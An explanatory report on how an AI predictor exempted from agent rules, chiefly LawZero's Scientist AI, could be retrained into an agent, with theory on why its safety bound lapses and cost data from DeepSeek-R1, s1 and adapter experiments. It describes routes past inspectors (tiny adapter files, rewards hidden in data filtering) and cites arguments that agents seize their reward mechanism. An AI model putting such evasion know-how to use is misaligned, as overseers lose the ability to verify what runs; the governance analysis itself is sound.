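# Converting an exempted predictive AI model into an agent after training

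## Exempted predictors, agents and the ways one becomes the other

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would restrict the development of AI agents, meaning systems that select actions to bring about outcomes. They would still let developers build predictors, meaning models trained only to estimate how likely statements or observations are, with no reward for what their answers bring about. According to the reasoning set out in *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, regulators should restrict agents because agents are the danger, and society should promote models that serve as tools because they look useful and largely harmless. An exempted predictor is a predictor that such a rule allows someone to train or hold.

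The trouble with the exemption is that a predictor can be turned into an agent after it is approved. For example, a laboratory trains a large predictor, and an inspector reads the training code, samples the data, confirms that the run used no reward, and approves the model. A month later, an employee copies the model to other machines and trains it for another week, rewarding it whenever it completes a task on a computer. The laboratory now has an agent. The inspector's report is still accurate for the original file, which still exists, but it contains little information about the model that is now running. Conversion means any later training that produces an agent from an exempted predictor's weights or outputs.

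The case is hypothetical, since no law or treaty in force appears to contain an exemption of this kind. So far, the idea exists only in proposals.

### Weights and the ways to change them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers that determine which output each input produces. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on an example, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further.

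In its first long stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually followed. This error is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or pursue tasks. Of today's systems, base models come closest to an exempted predictor.

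Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to different data. The developer collects examples of the desired output and trains the existing weights on them. Training on examples of helpful replies, which developers call instruction tuning, produces a chatbot. Training on recordings of someone operating a web browser produces a model that imitates those actions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no examples of the right output. The model produces something, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Predictive training lowers the average of −log p over a fixed dataset that people wrote, whereas RL raises the average reward over outputs the model generates. RL can therefore train into the weights any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour nobody demonstrated.

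Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of computer memory, so many people instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. For a layer whose weights form a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million, a common kind of adapter adds to that table the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. The two thin tables together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. This makes inspection harder, because the approved weights can sit unchanged on the disk while a small second file makes the model behave as something else.

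In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). This requires only enough of the teacher's outputs, not its weights, and anyone allowed to query the teacher can collect those outputs.

### Scientist AI

The main candidate for an exemption is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the Montréal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with up to 300 million Canadian dollars, so at least two governments take the idea of a powerful non-agent seriously. When LawZero announced the funding in September (LawZero, 2026), Germany's digital minister presented Scientist AI as an alternative to autonomous agents that might prove uncontrollable.

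The core of Scientist AI is a component called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of which words come next, so it can give a relatively high probability to a false sentence that people often write.

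The training data differ too. LawZero plans to sort every record into factual statements and communication acts. Factual statements include measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems. Communication acts record that a certain person claimed something at a certain time. For example, the dataset would record as fact that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but not that it does. The Predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether the claim itself is true. This is meant to let the model learn from human writing without learning to imitate the people who wrote it, who had aims of their own.

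The remaining condition is consequence-invariant training, in which the training signal never depends on what the model's predictions cause in the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) interpret this strictly in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their interpretation rules out RL on real-world outcomes, as well as saving several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose answers worked out best after release. Their formal argument that training will rarely produce a dangerous Predictor relies on this condition.

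Ordinary program code checks the Predictor's answers before users see them. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely releasing an answer is to cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they will, then a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer will cause harm, and the code therefore withholds it. This guardrail is separate from the Predictor's weights, so a person who has the weights can run them without it.

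Scientist AI is not finished. LawZero says it is still building the system, and Bengio and colleagues specify the sorting of the data only as a list of requirements, not as a completed algorithm. Experiments on conversion therefore use ordinary language models, which differ from the Predictor at least in their output. A base model emits text, which can serve directly as a command to a computer, whereas the Predictor emits a number. Early versions of Scientist AI may be closer to ordinary language models, because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a short-term plan to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and leaves training from scratch for the longer term.

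### What a predictor lacks

Agency comes in degrees. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of March 2026, divide it into three components:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it. A classifier trained on the −log p error has no such preference. If its designer counts one class double, it has one.
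- Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that humans risk losing control of an AI system only if it combines intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Their proposed Scientist AI would therefore be intelligent but have limited affordances and no goal-directedness.

From a converter's side the same list is a list of what to buy. Intelligence is the expensive item, and the exempted predictor supplies it. Affordances lie outside the weights, since a modest amount of code connects a model to a browser or a command line. That leaves goal-directedness, and here LawZero's own account is blunt. A language model trained to match human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, write Fornasiere and colleagues, but it "can easily be given goal-directedness" through scaffolding, instruction tuning or RL. (Scaffolding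 is program code that keeps asking a model what to do next and carries out the answers; it leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not conversion.)

That sentence is a remark about text predictors in an overview, and no measurement supports it. The only mechanism Fornasiere and colleagues spell out is imitation. Humans are agents, so a model that samples human-like text in a context that sets a goal will often behave like an agent. LawZero's sorted data should remove much of this imitated behaviour, and fine-tuning on recorded actions would put some of it back. RL does not strictly need it, but the model must sometimes succeed by chance, because training cannot reinforce a success that never occurs. A finished Scientist AI might therefore take longer to convert than a base model of equal ability, but nobody can say how much longer without one to test.

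LawZero does not claim that its design resists conversion. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes, and called for security measures and laws to deal with this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the formal paper, excludes deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems built on the Predictor from the safety case. It adds that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions. Fornasiere and colleagues do write that Scientist AI has no channel through which a user could instil a drive to intervene in the world. That may be right about a user who types questions, but a person with the weights could use training to do it.

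### Three routes to an agent

**Retraining the weights.** The holder of an exempted predictor trains it further with supervised fine-tuning, RL or both, updating all the weights or only an adapter. Developers usually fine-tune a language model on recordings of completed tasks first, so that it issues commands in a usable format, and then apply RL on tasks that a program can score. Someone converting Scientist AI would first have to make the network produce actions, for instance by attaching a new output layer or by starting from the generator, a separate component that proposes hypotheses in words for the Predictor to judge. The laboratory itself can do this retraining, as can any customer who receives the weights, or anyone at all if the laboratory publishes them.

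**Training another model on the outputs.** Here the converter never touches the weights. If the predictor is a language model, the converter can prompt it for plans and worked solutions and train a student to imitate them. Scientist AI returns probabilities, which would be more useful as a score. A separate model proposes an action, the converter asks the Predictor how likely the goal is if someone takes that action, and RL makes the promising actions more likely:

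reward for action a = Q(the goal comes about | someone takes action a)

where Q is the Predictor's answer. The Predictor stays honest and indifferent throughout this process, while the other model learns to pursue the goal. An examination of the approved weights would find nothing, because nothing in them has changed. What could stand in the way is the interface. Fornasiere and colleagues would bar public users from asking how agents behave and would filter out questions likely to lead to serious harm. Whether such a filter would catch a million separate questions, each of them innocent, is much less clear.

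An intruder or a disloyal employee can copy the model's weights without permission and then retrain the model as an agent. The engineering is the same as for a lawful holder, but a thief has no licence that could be revoked and doesn't expect to be inspected. The only safeguards left are the security that protected the file before the theft and any resistance to retraining that the developers built into the weights.

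### Why anyone would convert a predictor

The owner of a predictor that answers every question well may still have an economic reason to risk breaking a rule by turning it into an agent. A tool needs a person to read its output and act on it, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this person becomes the slowest part of the process as the tool improves. Suppose a model needs ten minutes to draft a decision and a person needs ten minutes to approve it. Removing the person halves the total time. If a better model drafts in one minute, removing the person cuts the total from eleven minutes to one. The reward for removing the person therefore grows with the quality of the model, and it would be largest for the predictors that an exemption is meant to encourage. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or even stop the adoption of agents,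 but holds that the pressure to adopt them never goes away.

The market of 2026 fits the argument. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a newsletter post from this year, says that when people discuss results from the latest models, they mean results from agents that run on those models. This is one observer's impression, though not an unusual one.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at, what to compute and which data to gather learns more from the same resources. *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, a May 2023 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, instead compares a model such as GPT to a forklift. The model supplies intellectual strength, and a driver, human or artificial, supplies the direction. Fine-tuning, RL or prompting can produce an artificial driver. Barak reasons that if most of an agent's intelligence comes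 from the model, many agents with competing aims can share it, which makes a world of many such agents more likely than a world controlled by one.

Barak's argument has some force against Gwern's on intelligence but almost none on motive, and it even makes the incentive to convert a predictor look stronger. On Gwern's view, a converted predictor starts behind a system that learned by acting from early on, and its owner must pay for a good deal of further training, whereas on Barak's view the exempted run has already done nearly all the necessary training. Developers have put much more computation into RL since 2023, so Gwern's view is probably somewhat closer to the truth than it was then. On either view, though, a strong predictor would be worth more to its owner as an agent.

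*LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes from this that it might be better to slow the development of tools and let agents arrive early, while they are weak. The post argues that people will build agents whatever the rules are, and that a large stock of capable tools will make those agents more dangerous when they arrive. This is the opposite of exempting predictive models while restricting agents. The argument assumes that restrictions on agents cannot hold, which is less plausible if conversion is expensive or easy to detect.

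## Theory: why a guarantee about training does not cover retrained weights

An inspector who approves a predictor needs a reason to believe it is safe. For Scientist AI, the most developed reason is a theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper by Bengio and colleagues from the summer of 2026. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that a certain kind of training produces a dangerous predictor. Retraining the predictor with a reward is a different kind of training, so the bound does not apply to the result.

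### The safety argument

Let Q be the Scientist AI Predictor and Q(y | x) its estimate of how likely a statement y is, given a context x. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would give y after starting from broad initial beliefs (the prior) and updating them correctly on every record in the dataset. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for so much data, so training lowers a loss J that is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every query. A real run stops before J reaches zero, and the concern is which of the many imperfect predictors it produces.

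Bengio and colleagues formally define consequence-invariance, the condition that the training signal never depends on what a predictor's answers cause. The definition applies to any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every coin not yet tossed. A training step from predictor Q to Q′ must be exactly as probable as the step from the relabelled Q to the relabelled Q′. Training that favours predictors for making one event happen rather than another, equally probable event fails this condition, because swapping the two events would reverse what it favours.

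Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves along the number line one step at a time, while published forecasts nudge it left or right. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 by pushing it right from everywhere below 5 and left from everywhere above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because the mirror image of the line is equally probable in advance, so if it pushes right at +3 it has to push left at −3. It could still hold the marker at 0, because mirroring the line leaves 0 in place. The protection therefore covers only goals that some relabelling, such as this mirroring, would move, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many such relabellings exist for a realistic harm.

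The word "dangerous" also has an exact definition. The designers name a harmful event H, such as the system's escape from human oversight, and choose a threshold. A predictor is dangerous if answering queries behind its guardrail, rather than withholding every answer, raises the log-odds of H by more than that threshold. Because the definition includes the guardrail, the theorem does not apply to a copy that runs without one.

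To count dangerous predictors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors by their loss and cut the range of losses into narrow intervals of equal width. The predictors whose loss falls in one interval form a loss band, and all of them are about equally far from the posterior. Two numbers then describe the danger:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialization, when the weights are still random.
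- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

The theorem is the inequality

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

and its proof takes a few lines. At any step of training, the dangerous share of a band is at most C_bad times what it was at the start, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these shares, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

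The argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small. The reason to expect a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the authors' example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm to 100 users requires the predictor to let through 100 harmful replies to each of them. If each of these errors occurred in one in a hundred predictors, independently of the others, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The authors call this an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

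The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. Training rewards agreement with the data, and nothing in its signal favors the dangerous predictors. Training could concentrate on them only by accident, if something that does affect it, such as gradient size, happened to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues argue for both claims but establish neither for a specific harm, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

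### What a later reward does to the bound

Suppose, for illustration, that R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 100. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million.

If someone applies reinforcement learning to the approved weights, rewarding an outcome that the harmful event would help bring about, R_shell doesn't change, because it describes random weights before any training. But C_bad can grow, because the reward depends on what the outputs bring about and makes predictors that earn it more common, however rare they were. If one in a billion predictors in a band was dangerous at the start, and the new run always ends at a dangerous one in that band, then C_bad must be at least 10⁹. The bound is then at least 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 1. The inequality still holds, but it no longer rules anything out because no probability exceeds 1.

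An appendix to the paper shows the same dependence in more detail. In it, Bengio and colleagues replace C_bad with a measure of how well the features available to training would identify the dangerous predictors within a band. In predictive training, these features include gradients and remaining errors, which they expect to carry little information about danger. Reinforcement learning adds the reward, and a reward for a harmful outcome is close to a label for danger. The authors acknowledge that training the Predictor on its own interactions, with feedback from the results, "leaves the setting analyzed here".

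A laboratory also cannot apply the theorem afresh with the approved predictor as the new starting point. The theorem assumes that training never reaches a predictor that had zero probability at initialization. Retraining that starts from one particular file gives every other predictor zero probability at initialization, so the assumption fails as soon as retraining changes the model's answers.

The paper also contains a simpler fallback result that does not use C_bad. As computation grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the Predictor eventually is too. This holds only while the posterior remains the training target, and training on a reward changes that target.

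The retrained model may still be safe. A company that rewards a converted predictor for booking flights may well get a harmless travel agent, but it would have to show this in some other way, because the theorem no longer provides any evidence of safety.

### A property of the process, not of the file

The theorem describes all the predictors that a training process might have produced and how probable each one was. Similarly, if a program generates a password by drawing twelve characters at random, an auditor can establish by reading the program that the result is very unlikely to be somebody's birthday. If the user then edits the password, the audit is still correct about the program, but it is no longer a reason to trust the password.

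Some properties belong to a file of weights, such as its size or its score on a test, and an inspector can measure them again after any change. One version of consequence-invariance is also such a property: whether a finished predictor gives the same answers under every permitted relabelling of the future. But Bengio and colleagues place their requirement on the training process rather than on the Predictor itself. They consider passing this test too much to hope for during training, because an ordinary predictor makes lopsided errors and one with random weights almost certainly fails.

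The paper adds that this requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from a model's answers alone. To show a violation, a tester would have to find a relabelling that preserves every prior probability and also moves the events in question. Tests of R_shell are similarly one-sided. The paper suggests training many predictors from independent random starts and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it. An inspector who receives a retrained file without its history therefore cannot recover the guarantee by questioning the model. The evidence for it was in the training code, the data and the rule for choosing among saved versions.

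The guarantee can still hold after later training. Bengio and colleagues allow a laboratory to add new observations to the dataset, including observations of what earlier predictions led to, and run the same procedure on the larger set. The larger dataset defines a new posterior, and the argument applies to the new run on the same terms. The guarantee depends on whether the further training keeps the conditions, so a rule that treated every change of weights alike would forbid harmless updates.

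### From predictor to agent in one formula

The target that a reward puts in place of the posterior has an exact form. Let p(a) be the probability that a predictor gives to an action a, such as a command that a person at a computer might type next. Let r(a) be the reward for that action. Developers who apply reinforcement learning to language models usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so they look for the new distribution π that maximises

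E_π[r(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ p).

The first term is the average reward when π chooses the actions. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/p(a)) over actions drawn from π, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The number β sets the price of each nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is

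π*(a) = p(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(a) = β · (log π*(a) − log p(a) + log Z). Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the log p(a) terms cancel, and what remains is

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part is fixed, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

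So the optimal agent is the predictor with its probabilities reweighted. In a simple example, the predictor gives one action a probability of 0.01, that action has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and β is 0.2. The factor exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the rewarded action's weight becomes 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, while the others keep a combined weight of 0.99. Dividing by the total of 2.47 gives the rewarded action a probability of about 0.60, so the agent usually takes an action that the predictor gave a 1% chance. The agent's divergence from the predictor is about 2.1 nats. Always taking the action would raise it to 4.6 nats, and the added penalty would outweigh the extra reward. The objective is 0.18 at the optimum, 0.08 for always taking the action and 0.01 for the unchanged predictor.

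A smaller penalty weight β lets training change the model more. At β = 1 the probability of the same action rises only to about 0.03, but at β = 0.1 it exceeds 0.99. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, and they cite several language tasks in which models trained this way became repetitive and less fluent. At some value of β the predictor becomes an agent, but the formula does not show where this happens.

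*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on agents built from black-box models, proves the same result for whole sequences of steps. The reward can then depend on how a long task ends, and p comes from what the predictor has learned about how such tasks usually go.

A converter does not need reinforcement learning to reach this optimum. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, and they mention filtering as one such method. In the example above, the converter could draw 10,000 actions from the predictor, of which about 100 earn the reward. It would keep all of these and keep each of the other 9,900 with probability 1/148, which leaves about 67 of them. The rewarded action would make up 100 of the 167 actions kept, or 60 per cent. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these actions, with the −log p error of predictive training, then leads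 towards the same π*.

An inspector who reads the code of that last run will find a fixed dataset and a prediction loss but no reward, because the reward was used earlier to select which records to keep. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the prior and the dataset not be chosen to steer what happens after deployment, and they place deliberately engineered data outside the scope of their guarantee. A legal test for consequence-invariance would therefore have to cover where the data came from as well as how the training code used it.

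### Does staying close to the predictor help?

Korbak and colleagues interpret their formula as Bayesian inference, with the predictor as the prior, the reward as evidence and π* as the posterior. Mathematically, the retrained model is still a predictor, but of what would come next given that the result scores well. This offers little reassurance about conversion, because a system that picks the rewarded action 60 per cent of the time because of the reward is selecting actions to bring about an outcome, whatever the calculation is called.

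Real training may also depart from the formula. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on building AI that accepts correction and shutdown, reserves the word "predictor" for models without any fine-tuning that damages calibration. (A calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence.) The essay cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, in which fine-tuning clearly worsened the model's calibration on MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination. This suggests that fine-tuning can damage the calibration for which a predictor was exempted, though it doesn't prove goal-seeking, and the essay doesn't claim that it does.

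Regulators could not ensure safety just by limiting how far retraining may move a model from the original. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives such a limit some support, since the reward changes the predictor only modestly when the penalty is strong. But in the worked example, a divergence of 2.1 nats is already enough to make a rare action the usual one. A divergence averaged over everything the model does could also hide a large change in the few situations that matter.

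*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result against relying on the penalty. It proves mathematically that penalising an agent for departing from a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do does not reliably control a sufficiently advanced agent. The formula above suggests part of the reason. Making an action certain incurs a penalty of log(1/p) nats, and a cautious predictor keeps some probability on whatever it cannot rule out, so in an unfamiliar situation even very strange behaviour may incur only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the result is plausibly relevant in practice, though they considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the exact failure. Their proposed remedy, which changes the principle to "Don't do anything I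 mightn't do", remains theoretical.

The lack of a guarantee matters even when the person converting the model has a harmless goal. In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues argued that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward is one that takes control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. They compare the agent to a bear that performs tricks for fish as a cub and, once grown, takes the fish from the trainer's hand. The argument is about optimal policies, and a week of retraining doesn't produce one. But the argument gets stronger as the model becomes more intelligent, and an exempted predictor would supply that intelligence.

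### Rare by chance and easy to find

In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio defends non-agentic predictors by arguing that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that steers the world towards a difficult goal if it doesn't select for one. This argument seems at first to cover conversion. Bengio measures agency by how hard it would be to achieve a goal by luck. In the board game Go, he supposes, one move in a hundred is good, and a game takes about 100 moves. Random play then finds a winning line with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200, so picking out such a line takes about 660 bits of information. By this measure, the share of all possible predictors that steer the world towards a difficult goal shrinks exponentially as the goal gets harder.

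This argument is persuasive about accidents, and the same reasoning supports a small R_shell, but it doesn't apply to somebody who searches on purpose. For example, the probability of winning play in Go arising by accident may be 10^−200, yet AlphaGo, a program that learned partly through reinforcement learning, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Feedback about winning and losing supplied the missing bits of information.

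The formula explains why an action's rarity offers so little protection. With a reward of 1 for the wanted action and 0 for the rest, raising an action from probability p to about one half requires 1/β to be roughly log(1/p). This value is 4.6 for an action with probability one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million, so the reward needs only three times as much weight for an action that is 10,000 times rarer.

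Finding the behaviour is harder than this suggests, and how hard depends on how often the approved predictor, once connected to actions, succeeds at the task before any reward arrives. The sparsity argument concerns a different quantity, the share of agents among random predictors. That share would matter if the converter began with random weights. With a 10^−200 chance of complete success and no reward for anything less, the converter would almost certainly never receive one. But converters begin with a trained predictor. One that has learned from records of human games and can produce moves will play roughly as well as the people in the records, so it already wins some of the time.

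In the talk, Bengio sets two conditions on training. It can't use online reinforcement learning on errors that the AI makes in the real world, and it can't have the AI anticipate how its predictions might influence its future errors. Someone who converts the model into an agent removes these conditions.

### Whether a Scientist AI would be harder to convert

The formula starts from p(a), a distribution over actions. A language model provides one directly, whereas a finished Scientist AI would return only the probability of a statement and keep no memory between queries. LawZero says that nobody trains its Predictor to act in the world or hold conversations, so the weights would contain no partly formed assistant for a converter to bring out. Bengio and colleagues also specify that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. A converter would have to build the connection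 between probabilities and actions before any reward could have an effect. These differences are the best argument that conversion would take more effort than experiments on language models suggest.

However, the design already contains some of the missing pieces. Bengio and colleagues claim that one could in principle recover ordinary next-word prediction from the Predictor by querying it, for any opening of a text, for the probability that each fragment in the vocabulary comes next. Without optimization, a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments would require 50,000 queries for each fragment of output, which is very slow but would provide the distribution that the formula needs. They make this claim to show that their system loses none of a language model's expressive power, and they have not tested it. The complete system also contains the generator, which Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer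 in the formal paper. It already produces language, and whoever steals or receives the weights would presumably get it along with the Predictor.

There are reasons to expect converting the model to take extra work, but no theorem establishes how much. The safety bound limits the probability of an accident during the original training and sets no minimum on the computation, data or skill needed to convert the model afterward. Researchers have measured the resources required only for language models, in experiments that train agents from the models' weights.

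A model may also keep a behaviour after the guarantee covering it has lapsed. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained language-model agents to act safely and then trained them again to be more helpful. After the second stage, 84 per cent of the gain in safety remained, although the researchers had expected most of it to be lost. A predictor's caution or honesty might likewise outlast some later training, even though no proof covers it any more. The experiment is a weak comparison for conversion, because its second stage rewarded helpfulness and did not aim to remove the safe behaviour. Someone converting a predictor into an agent would have good reason to train directly against any habits that got in the way of the reward.

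## Experiments that train agents from predictive weights

No finished Scientist AI exists to convert, so the evidence comes from base models, many of which researchers have retrained. Most of their experiments reward correct answers to mathematics problems. A model trained this way chooses its words to reach a result, which makes it an agent in a narrow sense, but it does not operate a browser or a command line. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the resources needed to give a predictor a goal than about those needed to make it act in the world.

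### Reinforcement learning on a base model

The best-documented case comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the training of DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the results of applying RL directly to that base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. The company named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

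At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping the reasoning and the final answer in the required format, and it ignored the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

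If 4 of the 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The advantage is then about 1.7 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

Over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward did not require them.

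The run used 512 H800 GPUs (chips for training models) for 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The predictive training of the base model had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same rate, so RL added just under 4 per cent to the cost. Neither figure includes earlier trial runs, and someone without DeepSeek's experience would probably need more of them.

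R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To get a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with RL, which cost a further $92,000. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems, hardly more than R1-Zero, but it followed instructions much better.

DeepSeek penalised R1-Zero slightly for drifting from a reference model, but every 400 steps it replaced that reference with the latest version of R1-Zero. The penalty may have slowed each stretch of training, but it did not limit the final model's total drift from the base model. A rule that limited drift would therefore have to measure it from the original predictor throughout training.

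DeepSeek's result seems to extend to other models. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that applying RL directly to Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B also raised test accuracy and made the answers longer.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Supervised fine-tuning can cost far less than RL when good examples already exist. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost $14 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from 8 before fine-tuning. When they also inserted "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, it solved 17.

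The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random, only for length, or only for variety gave AIME scores about 30 points lower on average than training on the chosen 1,000. Training on the full pool of 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the chosen set. Correctness seems to have mattered less, since only 53.6 per cent of the chosen solutions reached the right answer.

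Fourteen dollars underestimates the cost of conversion, because Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and took worked solutions from Gemini, a Google model that already reasoned well. Someone with only a base model would also need to do the instruction tuning and find a source of good solutions. The experiment does suggest that the last step costs almost nothing once both are available.

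### Adapters

A very small adapter can be enough for RL. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares adapters with full retraining. The researchers used RL to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems. An adapter's size depends on its rank, the width of its two thin tables. Even at rank 1, where each table is a single column or row, the adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full retraining, within the noise of the experiment. On harder problems, another base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had almost identical learning curves with full retraining and with adapters of different sizes.

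The rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, or 0.04 per cent of the model's 8 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter would take up 6 megabytes and the model 16 gigabytes.

Thinking Machines Lab had expected a small adapter to be enough because a reward carries little information, at most one bit if each answer is marked right or wrong. The runs on one of the problem sets used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the adapter's 3 million numbers. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, which would fit in less than a megabyte. The lab predicts that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero but did not test this.

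Adapters also reduce the hardware needed. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full retraining usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. A company permitted to run an exempted predictor may therefore already own nearly all the chips it would need to turn that predictor into an agent.

*Structure Over Scale*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds that RL can fail suddenly and irrecoverably when an adapter's rank exceeds a certain threshold. This would stop a developer who carelessly set the rank too high, but it is a weak obstacle to conversion because the smallest adapters work so well.

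### From answers to actions

There is less evidence for agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek tested both models on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix reported bugs in real software projects. R1-Zero fixed 43.2 per cent of them and R1 fixed 49.2 per cent. DeepSeek credits little of this to RL, which it did not use extensively on software engineering because checking each fix takes a long time. It concedes that R1 was not a huge improvement on DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot made from the same base model. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, although DeepSeek expected that training it to do so would not be hard.

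Checking answers can take a long time. If testing one repair took five minutes, testing the 512 answers in a single step of R1-Zero's training would take 43 hours of computer time, and all 10,400 steps would take about 440,000 hours. Many ordinary computers can share that work, but someone has to pay for them and build the system that runs the tests.

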